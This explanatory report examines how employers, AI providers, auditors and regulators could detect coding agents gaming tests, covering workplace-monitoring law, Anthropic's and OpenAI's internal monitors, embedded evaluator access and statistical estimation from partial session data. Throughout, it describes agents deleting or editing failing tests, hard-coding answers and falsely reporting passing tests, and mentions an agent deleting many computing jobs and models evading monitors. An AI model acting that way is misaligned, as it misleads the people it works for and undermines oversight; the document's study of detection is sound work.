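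Article 88 of the GDPR lets EU member states make more specific rules for employment, by law or by collective agreement. Those rules must protect employees' dignity and fundamental rights, particularly where the employer uses monitoring systems. The Court of Justice held in March 2023 that a national rule doesn't qualify if it merely repeats the GDPR. The case concerned teachers in the German state of Hesse, but the main employment provision in Germany's federal act has almost the same wording as the Hesse rule. Many German employers therefore now rely on the GDPR's own grounds. In December 2024 the Court held that agreements between employers and staff representatives must also meet the GDPR's requirements, including necessity, so the Hamburg retailer can't use such an agreement to legalise an excessive scan.

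If the retailer has a works council, the body that German employees elect to represent them, it still needs the council's agreement. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act requires this before an employer introduces a technical system intended to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court interprets "intended" to include any system capable of such monitoring. That includes a scan that links sessions to developers, whatever the retailer wants to learn. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides.

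An employer let its staff use ChatGPT without the works council's agreement, and in January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court refused to stop it. The staff used their own accounts and the employer couldn't see their data, whereas a retailer that collects transcripts can see its staff's data.

German courts also limit what an employer may do with the results. In 2017 the Federal Labour Court considered the dismissal of a web developer whose employer had installed a keylogger, software that records every keystroke. The employer had installed it without concrete suspicion of a crime or serious breach, so the court refused to let it use the evidence. An employer that scanned transcripts to count the agent's faults and then used the transcripts to dismiss somebody would risk the same result.

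French law requires employers to tell staff in advance how they will be monitored. In December 2024 the CNIL fined a property company €40,000, partly for software that measured periods without keyboard or mouse activity and took screenshots. Claude Code's active-time metric, which isn't needed to find an edited test, is much less intrusive, but an employer that used it to judge how hard people work would be moving closer to that kind of monitoring.

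The invoicing company must follow UK law. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, published guidance on monitoring workers in October 2023. It expects employers to choose the least intrusive means, tell workers what they collect and why, and carry out an impact assessment where the risk is high. It considers consent usually unsuitable and accepts secret monitoring only in exceptional cases. A company that runs the original tests before opening any transcript can cite that order as evidence that it considered less intrusive means.

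US employers have much more freedom to monitor staff, but New York requires written notice of electronic monitoring, and larger employers in California must tell staff what personal information they collect and why.

The EU's AI Act also applies to some scans. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, or to make decisions about promotion or dismissal. A scan that labels the agent's edits and keeps no names has a different purpose. If the retailer used the same labels to rank developers, the system would probably become high-risk, and the retailer could take on the provider's duties because it had changed the system's purpose. An employer must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. The Act originally set these duties to start in August 2026, but the AI part of the Digital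 Omnibus provides for postponing them to December 2027.

The Act separately bans most AI systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data. The ban doesn't cover inferring frustration from the words of a prompt, because text isn't biometric data. It could cover inferring frustration from how someone types, but searching for edited tests requires neither.

### Keeping the scan on the agent

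Most of these legal problems become smaller if the employer designs the scan so that it can't easily measure people. The works council and the regulator will care more about what the system can do than about a promise in its manual. For the Hamburg retailer, a sensible design would include the following:

- The collector replaces the developer's email address with a random session number and drops active time and lines of code before storing anything. Somebody outside the management line holds the key, for cases that need a repair.
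- Labels describe the agent's act, such as "agent changed expected value without approval", and include the model version.
- An alert goes to the developer or the person already reviewing the code. Managers receive totals, and only for groups large enough to hide individuals.
- The works agreement rules out using the results in appraisals and sets a short deletion period.

Replacing names with random numbers protects little in a team of two, where everybody knows who worked on the delivery charges. Such a team should keep the results to itself.

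A session is difficult to classify when the developer typed "just make the test pass, I need this by five". The agent followed an instruction, so the transcript is evidence about the developer. It would be wrong to blame the agent, but reporting the session to a manager would turn the scan into surveillance of staff. The retailer could record only "approved by the user", with an exception in the works agreement for serious matters, such as a deliberately disabled payment check. It should settle this before the first scan, because staff are unlikely to trust a rule it writes after finding a culprit.

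### AI companies and their own staff

As employers, Anthropic and OpenAI face the same questions, and both have published figures on monitoring their staff's sessions. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that a monitor covered more than 90% of its employees and ran on at least 10% of their code edits and commands. It produced about 10,000 positives a week. Another model filtered out common false alarms, and software summarised the rest. A researcher read those summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

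Anthropic had expanded the system by April, when it described two monitors with different sampling rates. The August risk report gives nearly the same rates, which *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) reproduces. OpenAI said in March that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic with GPT-5.4 Thinking, which received the full conversation, including the agent's reasoning.

| | Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic, August 2026 | OpenAI, March 2026 |
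|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Over 90% of staff; at least 10% of code edits and commands | Most internal users; all replies with extended thinking from the most common agent programs, and a fuller check on 25% of potentially impactful steps from common coding agents | 99.9% of internal coding traffic |
| Human review | About 20 transcripts a week | About 50 transcripts a week | Higher-severity cases, within 30 minutes |
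| Outside the monitor | A small minority who opted out | Some users and some non-coding use, most of which Anthropic still logs | Under 0.1% of traffic, mainly from bespoke or local setups |

The percentages aren't comparable, because they count different things. Anthropic samples individual steps, and its monitor also reads what came before each one. If a session has 20 eligible steps and each has an independent 25% chance of selection, the monitor has a 99.7% chance of examining at least one. If each step has a 10% chance, that falls to 88%. A low sampling rate can therefore reach most long sessions, though not every part of them. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), roughly half the text from agent programs reaches the fuller monitor. At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced that offline monitoring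 now covered most other internal use of agents based on its frontier models.

None of these figures measures how often agents game tests. The August monitors look for severe violations of the user's intent and for agents deceiving the user. A false test report could count as deception, but an ordinary hard-coded date would probably not count as a severe violation. OpenAI reported that its models could be too eager to get around restrictions to achieve the user's goal. This category is closer to test gaming but is still much broader.

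Both companies can monitor so widely largely because the code is their own. They have less freedom to monitor sessions that involve user data. Some of the Anthropic staff who opted out in February were using Claude Code with such data, and the monitor couldn't yet provide the necessary privacy protections. The Hamburg retailer has the same problem with its delivery records.

Gaps in logging also make incidents harder to investigate. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident in which an agent deleted a large number of computing jobs while working for an employee whose AI use Anthropic didn't log. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record that could confirm this.

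The purpose of such a system can also expand. According to a passage thezvi quotes, Anthropic plans to centralise the logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for concerning behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. An AI company has good reason to worry about staff who might steal a model, but employees who accepted a monitor for their agents would then be monitored themselves. Both companies have European offices, where the rules on workplace monitoring apply.

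### What reaches the model provider

A customer that finds a gamed test has no general legal duty to report it, so the provider may never hear about it. The AI Act will require users of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the provider, but a coding agent is not normally a high-risk system, and a misread date is very unlikely to count as a serious incident. If the faulty code exposes personal data, the customer may have to notify a regulator within 72 hours, but that duty does not require it to tell the provider.

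Anthropic says its staff often learn of significantly strange behaviour through thumbs-down ratings, emails and posts on social media. These voluntary reports work for bizarre behaviour, but a developer who finds a hard-coded date is more likely to fix it than to report it.

The Sacramento firm has stronger reasons to stay silent. Sending the session through `/feedback` would let Anthropic keep the firm's code for five years, which the firm's contract with the hospital may forbid. The report would also be a written admission that the firm had accepted software without a safety check, and a patient's lawyer might later obtain it. The developer may worry about having approved the change. Any improvement to the model would help the firm's competitors as much as the firm.

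Some customers are willing to share much more. Anthropic's Development Partner Program lets an organisation's administrator provide material for training, but only from use of Anthropic's own API. Like other volunteers, these customers are unlikely to be typical.

A customer that wants to help without sharing its code can reproduce the fault in a small invented project. The Sacramento firm could write a booking program for a fictional hairdresser, give the agent the same kind of failing test, and send Anthropic the result if the agent deletes the test again. It could also send only the type of gaming, the model version and the number of cases. It would need to include the number of sessions it searched, because 12 deleted tests in 50 sessions and 12 in 50,000 call for very different responses.

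## Access for auditors, researchers and regulators

An outsider checking how often a provider's coding agent games tests would ideally examine a random sample of customers' sessions. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced giving an auditor such a sample. Researchers mostly use sessions that developers have made public. Regulators can demand information from a provider, but only about data it has kept.

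### Why consent to the provider doesn't cover an outsider

The freelancer who built the bakery's online shop let Anthropic use the session to improve its models. That permission covers one company and a limited set of purposes. The European Data Protection Board's Guidelines 05/2020 say that a request for consent under the GDPR should name every other controller that will rely on the consent. A university that received the transcript for its own study would be a new controller and would need its own legal ground. Anthropic would also need a legal ground for sharing the transcript.

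An auditor's independence makes its access to transcripts harder to justify legally. Acting as the provider's processor would avoid much of this difficulty, but an auditor that chooses its own questions and publishes its own conclusions looks more like a controller.

Contracts also limit outside access. A bank that lets a provider's approved reviewers open flagged sessions hasn't agreed to let another organisation do so, and a developer can't waive the bank's confidentiality. US disclosure law may also require consent. The simplest remedy is a permission request that specifies the outside group, its purpose and what it may publish.

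### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and their access to internal tools is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff.

The employee-level access that Anthropic gave six people at METR, a third-party evaluator, doesn't extend to customer data. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report on the announcement, lists customer data among the few categories that Anthropic withholds, along with privileged legal information and details of model architecture. Anthropic may share architecture details if they are highly relevant and someone inside the company explicitly approves, but the report mentions no similar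 exception for customer data.

METR's authority comes from a contract that Anthropic entered voluntarily. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within predefined categories and decides what falls within them. METR may say publicly what access it received.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the October announcement describes. It redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that it had relied on redacted material.

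Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and trade, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. An audit of test gaming could lead to a similar dispute if the provider let the auditor publish the rate of gaming but redacted the detector's errors.

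METR could still audit a scan without reading customer transcripts by inspecting the detector's instructions, running invented sessions through it and recalculating the totals. These checks would test the provider's method but wouldn't measure the detector's error rate on customers' code.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which studies whether models work against their developers) and Goodfire (which analyses models' internal workings). The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot appears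 much more restrictive.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that give assessors some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, depending on the assessment. These include versions of a model saved during training, source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems. The first assessments focus on models during training and internal use.

The quoted terms neither grant nor exclude access to customer transcripts. The training data might contain conversations from users who allowed training, so an assessor could come across some. But the assessor couldn't reliably estimate a rate from those conversations, because OpenAI selected them for training.

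Transluce's assessment is the most closely related to test gaming. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its plan to study how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can read the raw reasoning of a handful of models and a large number of transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. They can ask for more access, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refuses.

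Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI has to approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete findings, including those it can't publish, go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. It can read transcripts from the run and search for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. If the run includes coding tasks with automated tests, METR may see a model learning to pass the tests without solving the tasks, but it won't learn how often the released agent does this for a customer such as a bank.

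Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project by six staff. One of its questions is whether models have tried to subvert their own or their successors' controls during internal use at OpenAI, which is real work but not that of outside users. The terms quoted in the paper bar Apollo from publishing what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report that it declined.

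Even auditors with unlimited access to the model would not see all of a coding agent. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, said at a conference in October that evaluators who test only the model may miss the effect of the software around it. For example, Cursor might instruct a model to rerun the tests before reporting success while another tool might not, and an audit at OpenAI wouldn't necessarily reveal that difference.

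### Sessions that developers publish or donate

Researchers can bypass the provider by asking developers for their session transcripts. The bakery's freelancer, for example, could give a university a copy of Claude Code's local transcript. In its request, the university could identify itself and state whether it will publish the transcript. The freelancer would still need the bakery's permission to share its code and would have to remove customers' details.

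A company might prefer to run the researchers' detector itself and return only counts. The researchers would then have to trust the company's results, or ask it to run the detector on invented sessions for which they already knew the correct results.

The developers whose sessions appear in SWE-chat opted into public logging, which is clearer permission than a training-data setting provides, but colleagues named in the logs may not have consented.

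Agent-written changes in public repositories provide much larger samples. AIDev, which Li, Zhang and Hassan released in 2025, contains more than 456,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from five coding agents. The developers had already made these changes public, so the researchers didn't recruit them individually. Like a company's code-review history, pull requests can show edited tests and some hard-coded answers. They also include rejected proposals.

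A pull request doesn't contain the developer's conversation with the agent, so researchers who have only the pull request can't see false claims the agent made only in that conversation. They can also miss an agent's work when a developer submits it without a label or other sign of the agent. AIDev's original study compared how quickly agents worked and how often projects accepted their changes, but it didn't measure test gaming.

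The table compares the main public sources for this purpose with WildChat, the public collection of ordinary chats.

| Collection | Size | Permission | Evidence on test gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | Almost 18,000 coding sessions | Developers opted into public logging | Only Transluce's rates for two broader categories, 1.9% and 1.8% |
| Tang and colleagues' collection | 20,574 coding sessions | Largely from public projects | False reports among developers' complaints, with no rate per session |
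| AIDev | Over 456,000 pull requests | Already public; no individual recruitment | No rate in the original study |
| WildChat | 1 million chats | Users explicitly agreed to collection and release | No coding-agent rate |

### Using old public chats to test new models

OpenAI tested whether outsiders could use WildChat instead of private conversations to predict a model's behaviour. WildChat's creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for permission to publish de-identified chats (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*).

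*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* applied Deployment Simulation's replay method to about 100,000 WildChat conversations and compared the results with real ChatGPT use. Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. If the real rate were 1%, an error of 2.44 times would give an estimate of 2.44% or about 0.41%, and an error of 1.75 times would give 1.75% or about 0.57%.

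WildChat was surprisingly useful even though its chats were two to three years out of date. It correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would get 50%. That accuracy is enough to help an outsider decide what to investigate, but too low to settle a close comparison between two models.

Individual predictions can also be much further off than the average error. In a five-model version of the analysis, Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of predictions based on WildChat were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For a real rate of 1%, that range runs from about 0.09% to 11%.

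Most outsiders also can't see a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error for the model's own misconduct from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. For concealed uncertainty, where the model hides its doubts, the error roughly tripled in the five-model analysis.

The results are least encouraging for coding agents. Errors in the six categories most closely connected to agents' work, including misrepresenting completed work and lying about tools, were about 37 times as large as those in the other categories. About two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, so they contain little of the long work in which an agent edits files and runs tests.

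Even that comparison took its real rate from ChatGPT conversations, which include far fewer agent sessions than Codex traffic does. An outsider therefore shouldn't use the factor of 2.44 as a margin of error for test gaming. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* calls for separate validation in settings with agents.

SWE-chat would be a more suitable starting point. Because many of its projects are public, a researcher could restore the code as it was when a session began, give a new model the same instruction and run the original tests. The researcher would not have to invent test results, although databases and other outside services might still be missing. Only a provider could check whether the resulting rate matched the rate in its private sessions. OpenAI has made this comparison for WildChat, and publishing a similar one for a coding dataset would help outsiders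 without revealing any customer's code.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, to assess and reduce that risk. They must also track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act doesn't require providers to scan customers' sessions for test gaming, and it doesn't override zero data retention (ZDR) agreements.

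Providers can use the general-purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to demonstrate compliance with the EU AI Act. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed it. Its safety chapter calls for appropriate monitoring after release and lists example methods, including user feedback, channels for reporting problems, bug bounties, and privacy-preserving logging and analysis of inputs and outputs. Providers can choose among these, so they can monitor a model without storing every session. Signatories are also expected to give independent evaluators adequate free access to their models, but this access doesn't include users' transcripts.

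A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to outcomes such as death, serious harm to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code's deadline for the first report depends on the harm, ranging from 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health other than death. The deadline for a death is 10 days.

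If the Sacramento firm sold its booking system to a hospital in Lyon, and the deleted test led to serious harm to a patient, the model provider might have to report the incident. The provider would first have to learn of the harm. The Code expects signatories to make reporting easier for users and to check outside sources such as the news. Under ZDR, the provider would probably have to ask the firm for its copy of the session. If a developer noticed the deletion and restored the test before anyone used the system, there would be no serious incident to report.

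The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and other information it needs to assess compliance, and evaluate a model through an API, its source code or other technical means. It can also require a provider to reduce serious systemic risks or restrict a model's availability. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

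The Commission could therefore ask for the results of an existing scan, and perhaps for stored transcripts if it needed them to assess compliance. An order to reduce a serious risk could conceivably require more monitoring of future sessions, but edited tests in ordinary business software seem unlikely to justify such an order. The Act also leaves the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive in force, and the Commission must protect trade secrets, so it couldn't simply publish what it received.

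Data protection authorities can get stored transcripts more directly, because Article 58 of the GDPR lets them obtain the personal data they need from a controller or processor. They could check whether a scan was lawful and whether its labels identified developers. But their job is to enforce data protection law, which doesn't include measuring how often an agent cheats.

### What California and New York require

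Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. Developers must report such incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

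One kind of critical incident occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. SB 53 sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An agent that falsely tells the Sacramento firm that its tests pass doesn't meet this definition, because it has deceived a customer rather than its developer.

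New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The short deadline might lead a provider to improve its monitoring for extreme dangers, but the Act doesn't require it to search customers' coding sessions.

Neither state law requires a provider to scan those sessions or overrides a zero-data-retention agreement. SB 53 could still make a voluntary promise enforceable. If a large developer wrote in its safety framework that it would scan stored sessions for agents that disable safety checks, it would have to do so. The promise wouldn't override contracts that forbid scanning, so the developer would need to limit it to sessions it may lawfully examine.

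## Estimating how much of real use can be scanned

A provider may use only some of its customers' sessions for research. To estimate how often its agent games tests in all real use, it has to know what share of that use it can examine and allow for the chance that the rest is different.

In an invented example, a provider's coding agent handles a million sessions a week:

- 30% come from consumer plans whose users allow model improvement.
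- 10% come from consumer plans whose users refuse it.
- 35% run under standard commercial terms.
- 25% run under zero data retention (ZDR).

The provider stores content for 75% of sessions, which is all of them except the zero-data-retention (ZDR) sessions. But only 30% of sessions are open to research on improving the model, including research on test gaming.

### Users, sessions, tokens or revenue

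Those percentages would be very different in another unit. Suppose 80,000 people on consumer plans run five sessions a week each, and 40,000 people on business contracts run 15 each. A consumer session uses 1 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and a business session uses 2 million. Consumers pay a flat $5 a week, while businesses pay $2 per million tokens. Suppose also that consumers who allow research use the agent as much as those who refuse.

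| Unit | Share on consumer plans | Share open to improvement research |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 67% | 50% |
| Sessions | 40% | 30% |
| Tokens | 25% | 19% |
| Revenue | 14% | 11% |

The provider could truthfully announce that half its users allow research, although those users bring in only 11% of its revenue.

Sessions are the most sensible unit for a rate of test gaming, because a scan normally labels whole sessions. Counting tokens gives more weight to long sessions, so it is better for estimating how much of the agent's work is affected. With either unit, the provider should also report how many sessions involved tests. If half of the sessions didn't involve tests, a 2% rate across all sessions is a 4% rate among those where the agent could have gamed a test.

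### What companies publish

Most published figures are for revenue, which is the least useful unit here. Verity News, citing Anthropic's funding announcement of 12 February 2026, reports that enterprise use made up more than half of Claude Code's revenue. Consumer plans could still account for most sessions if businesses pay more per session, as they do in the example.

The mix was also changing quickly, so a split from February is a poor guide to December. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Code revenue doubled since Jan. 1* reported that business subscriptions to Claude Code had quadrupled since 1 January, and Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026) reported that weekly active users had doubled. If the number of active users per subscription stayed the same, the business share of users doubled in six weeks.

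Figures for the whole company are even harder to apply. In January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said enterprises made up 80% of its business, according to PYMNTS's *Enterprises Drive Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue to $19 Billion*. But Axios gives annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion for Claude Code and $14 billion for Anthropic, so Claude Code brought in about 18% of the company's revenue. Developers also use Anthropic's models through other coding tools, so the enterprise share of all coding sessions can't be worked out from these figures.

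A few large customers can also account for much of a company's revenue. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's confidential filing for its stock market listing, says that two unnamed customers each provided 12% of its revenue in 2025. A revenue-weighted estimate of how much use can be scanned could therefore move by 24 percentage points depending on the terms of those two customers' contracts. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that usage-based sales made up 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026, so Anthropic's revenue probably tracks the number of tokens used more closely than the number of users.

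The confidential filing also helps a little in estimating who holds the data. Sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds rose from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 47% in 2025. The cloud company stores some of those customers' sessions and Anthropic stores others, but the 47% isn't broken down by who stores the sessions, and it includes uses other than coding.

More than 50% of Cursor's users have Privacy Mode on, according to the March 2026 version of *安全性*, the Chinese edition of its security page. Cursor can therefore use the code of fewer than half its users to improve its product. The share of sessions it can use is probably lower still, because Privacy Mode is on by default for teams, and people who use Cursor at work probably use it more. Willison (2025) reported a figure of 50% from Cursor's documentation in May 2025, but both numbers are too rough to establish a trend.

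In March, Cursor described its ZDR agreement with Anthropic without limiting it to Privacy Mode. OpenAI, by contrast, could receive prompts from newer accounts that had Privacy Mode off. Cursor could therefore store some Claude sessions that Anthropic couldn't. Covered models, which require retention, have since become an exception to the ZDR agreement.

Providers do not monitor some deployments. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote of Claude Gov, its models for national security work, that "we do not currently monitor usage". Everyone who uses these models has at least a Secret clearance, and the models run in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Anthropic doesn't give the models' share of use. That share may be small, but Anthropic thought government use accounted for most of the sabotage risk that remained outside frontier AI developers. A provider that leaves out such deployments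 should describe its result as a rate for commercial use.

Apart from Cursor's rough figure for Privacy Mode, Anthropic, OpenAI, Cursor and GitHub don't appear to publish any of these numbers for their coding agents:

- The share of sessions on consumer plans, on standard commercial terms and under ZDR.
- The share of consumer sessions whose users allow model improvement.
- The share of sessions that a cloud company stores instead of the model provider.
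- The share of sessions in which a covered model changes the usual retention terms.

A provider could calculate all four from its account records without reading any transcripts. It would have to update them often, because some sessions that Anthropic stored in the summer may already have moved to customers' own servers, an option Bonifacic described in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026).

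### What each party can examine

In the invented example, the provider's classifiers may check all one million sessions for misuse, including those under ZDR. The table instead gives the shares of sessions that can be searched for test gaming. These shares are based on the assumption that consumers who allow model improvement also let people read their de-identified sessions, and that employers keep their own records and follow employment law.

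| Party | Storing content | Scanning for test gaming | Human review for this search | Model improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | 75% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| All employers together | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0%, unless they share sessions with the provider |
| All consumers together | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30%, through the provider |
| Outside auditor | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Together, the employers could examine twice as much use as the provider, but each can see only its own sessions. An employer with 1% of all use can't calculate an overall rate, and nobody combines the employers' results. The auditor could examine a larger share only with separate permission.

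If every business customer authorised the provider's search, the share of use it could scan would rise from 30% to 90%, though it would have to scan ZDR sessions as they ran. The remaining 10% comes from consumers who refused to let their sessions be used for model improvement.

A separate tool vendor could store some sessions that the model provider cannot. Suppose that two fifths of the ZDR sessions, or 10% of all sessions, come through another company's editor, and half of those have the editor's privacy setting off. The vendor could then store and study 5% of all sessions.

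Even the provider's 30% is an upper limit, because a consumer's permission doesn't determine what the provider may do with an employer's code or a bakery's customer records. If the provider had to exclude a tenth of these sessions for this reason, 27% would remain.

### How far the overall rate could differ

Suppose the provider scans the readable 30% and finds test gaming in 2% of those sessions. The overall rate combines this result with the unknown rate in the other 70%:

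overall rate = 30% × 2% + 70% × unknown rate

The readable sessions contribute 0.6 percentage points to the overall rate of test gaming. The overall rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.6%, if the agent never gamed tests in the unreadable sessions, to 70.6%, if it gamed them in every unreadable session. The scan alone can't rule out either extreme, though neither is believable.

Narrowing the range requires an assumption about how much the unread sessions differ from the readable ones. If the rate in unread sessions is between one-third and three times the rate in readable sessions, it is between 0.67% and 6%, and the overall rate is between about 1.1% and 4.8%.

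| Largest assumed difference | Lowest overall rate | Highest overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Factor of 2 | 1.3% | 3.4% |
| Factor of 3 | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| Factor of 5 | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Factor of 10 | 0.7% | 14.6% |
| No limit | 0.6% | 70.6% |

The figure of three is a guess. Anthropic found that novices reached verified success about half as often as other users, so large groups could quite possibly differ by a factor of two, although success isn't the same as honest testing. Individual users can differ much more. One user accounted for almost half of Transluce's severe monitor-evasion cases.

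Reading more sessions from the same 30% hardly helps. With a random sample of 10,000, the 95% margin on the 2% rate is:

1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 10,000) ≈ 0.3 percentage points

A sample of a million would reduce that to 0.03 points. But even if the provider knew the 2% exactly, the factor-of-three range would still run from 1.1% to 4.8%, because the uncertainty comes from sessions that were never in the sample.

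Access to new groups helps much more. If the provider could also read the standard commercial sessions and found the same 2% there, it would cover 65% of use. The factor-of-three range would narrow to 1.5% to 3.4%, and the highest possible rate with no assumption would fall from 70.6% to 36.3%.

Much of this uncertainty cancels out when the provider compares two models. If the readable rate falls from 2% to 1%, and the unread sessions have 2.5 times the readable rate under both models, the overall rate also halves, from 4.1% to 2.05%. It would halve with any other multiple too, as long as the multiple is the same for both models.

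Retention rules can change who uses a model. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Fable's data-retention issues among the reasons for Anthropic's weak third quarter. If banks avoided Fable because of its data retention while startups adopted it, comparing Fable with an older model would partly measure the difference between banks and startups. Where possible, the provider should compare the same customers before and after they switch models.

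### Ways to narrow the range

There are three practical ways to learn about the other 70% without opening all of it. To compare them, suppose each finds test gaming in 3% of the business sessions it covers, and the rate among sessions still out of reach is between 0.67% and 6%.

Customers could search their own sessions and report only totals, so no code would leave the company. If companies with a third of business use did this, they would add 20% of all sessions to the provider's 30%. The overall rate would then lie between 1.5% and 4.2%. However, the companies that report are likely to be those with good records and results they don't mind sharing, and they may use different definitions. The provider should choose companies at random before asking, give them all the same detector, and publish how many declined.

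Alternatively, the provider could pay a panel of companies for access to selected sessions. Suppose it invites 100 at random, all of similar size, and 40 accept and supply 250 sessions each. That makes 10,000 sessions, but sessions from one company resemble each other because they share code, tests and habits. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (sessions per company − 1) × correlation within a company

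If the correlation between sessions from the same company is only 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 249 × 0.02, or about 6. The 10,000 sessions then give about as much information as 1,700 independent ones, and the margin of error on the 3% rate is 0.8 percentage points. Recruiting more companies would be better than taking more sessions from each.

The 60 companies that declined are a bigger problem. Allowing for them puts the overall rate between 1.4% and 4.3%, which is no more precise than the estimate from customers' totals. But a panel lets people check the transcripts, so the provider learns what the gaming looks like and how often its detector is wrong. The provider could also offer more money to companies that first refused. If those that then accept have about the same rate as the early volunteers, the provider has less reason to worry about those that never accept. A panel of unpaid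 volunteers would be cheaper but would give the provider less control over who takes part.

If customers authorised live counts, the provider could cover all business sessions, including those under ZDR. Selection would then affect only the 10% of sessions that come from consumers who refused. As with any live scan, the main uncertainty would be the detector's false positive rate. An error of half a percentage point in that rate would move the estimate for business sessions by about 0.6 points in either direction.

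| Method | Sessions covered, including the readable 30% | Range for the overall rate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' totals | 50% | 1.5% to 4.2% | Which companies choose to report |
| Paid panel | A sample representing 54% | 1.4% to 4.3% | Refusals, and similar sessions within each company |
| Live counts | 90% | 2.1% to 3.4% | Detector errors that nobody can check |

Live counts give the narrowest range, even with no assumption about the consumers who refused. They would put the highest possible rate at about 12.8%, compared with 70.6% from the readable sessions alone. They are also the hardest to arrange, since every business customer would have to agree.

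A provider could start with live counts for the customers that agree, and ask a random sample of those customers to check some flagged and unflagged sessions in their own records. If all business customers took part and their checks removed the detector's error, the overall rate in the example would be between 2.5% and 3.0%.
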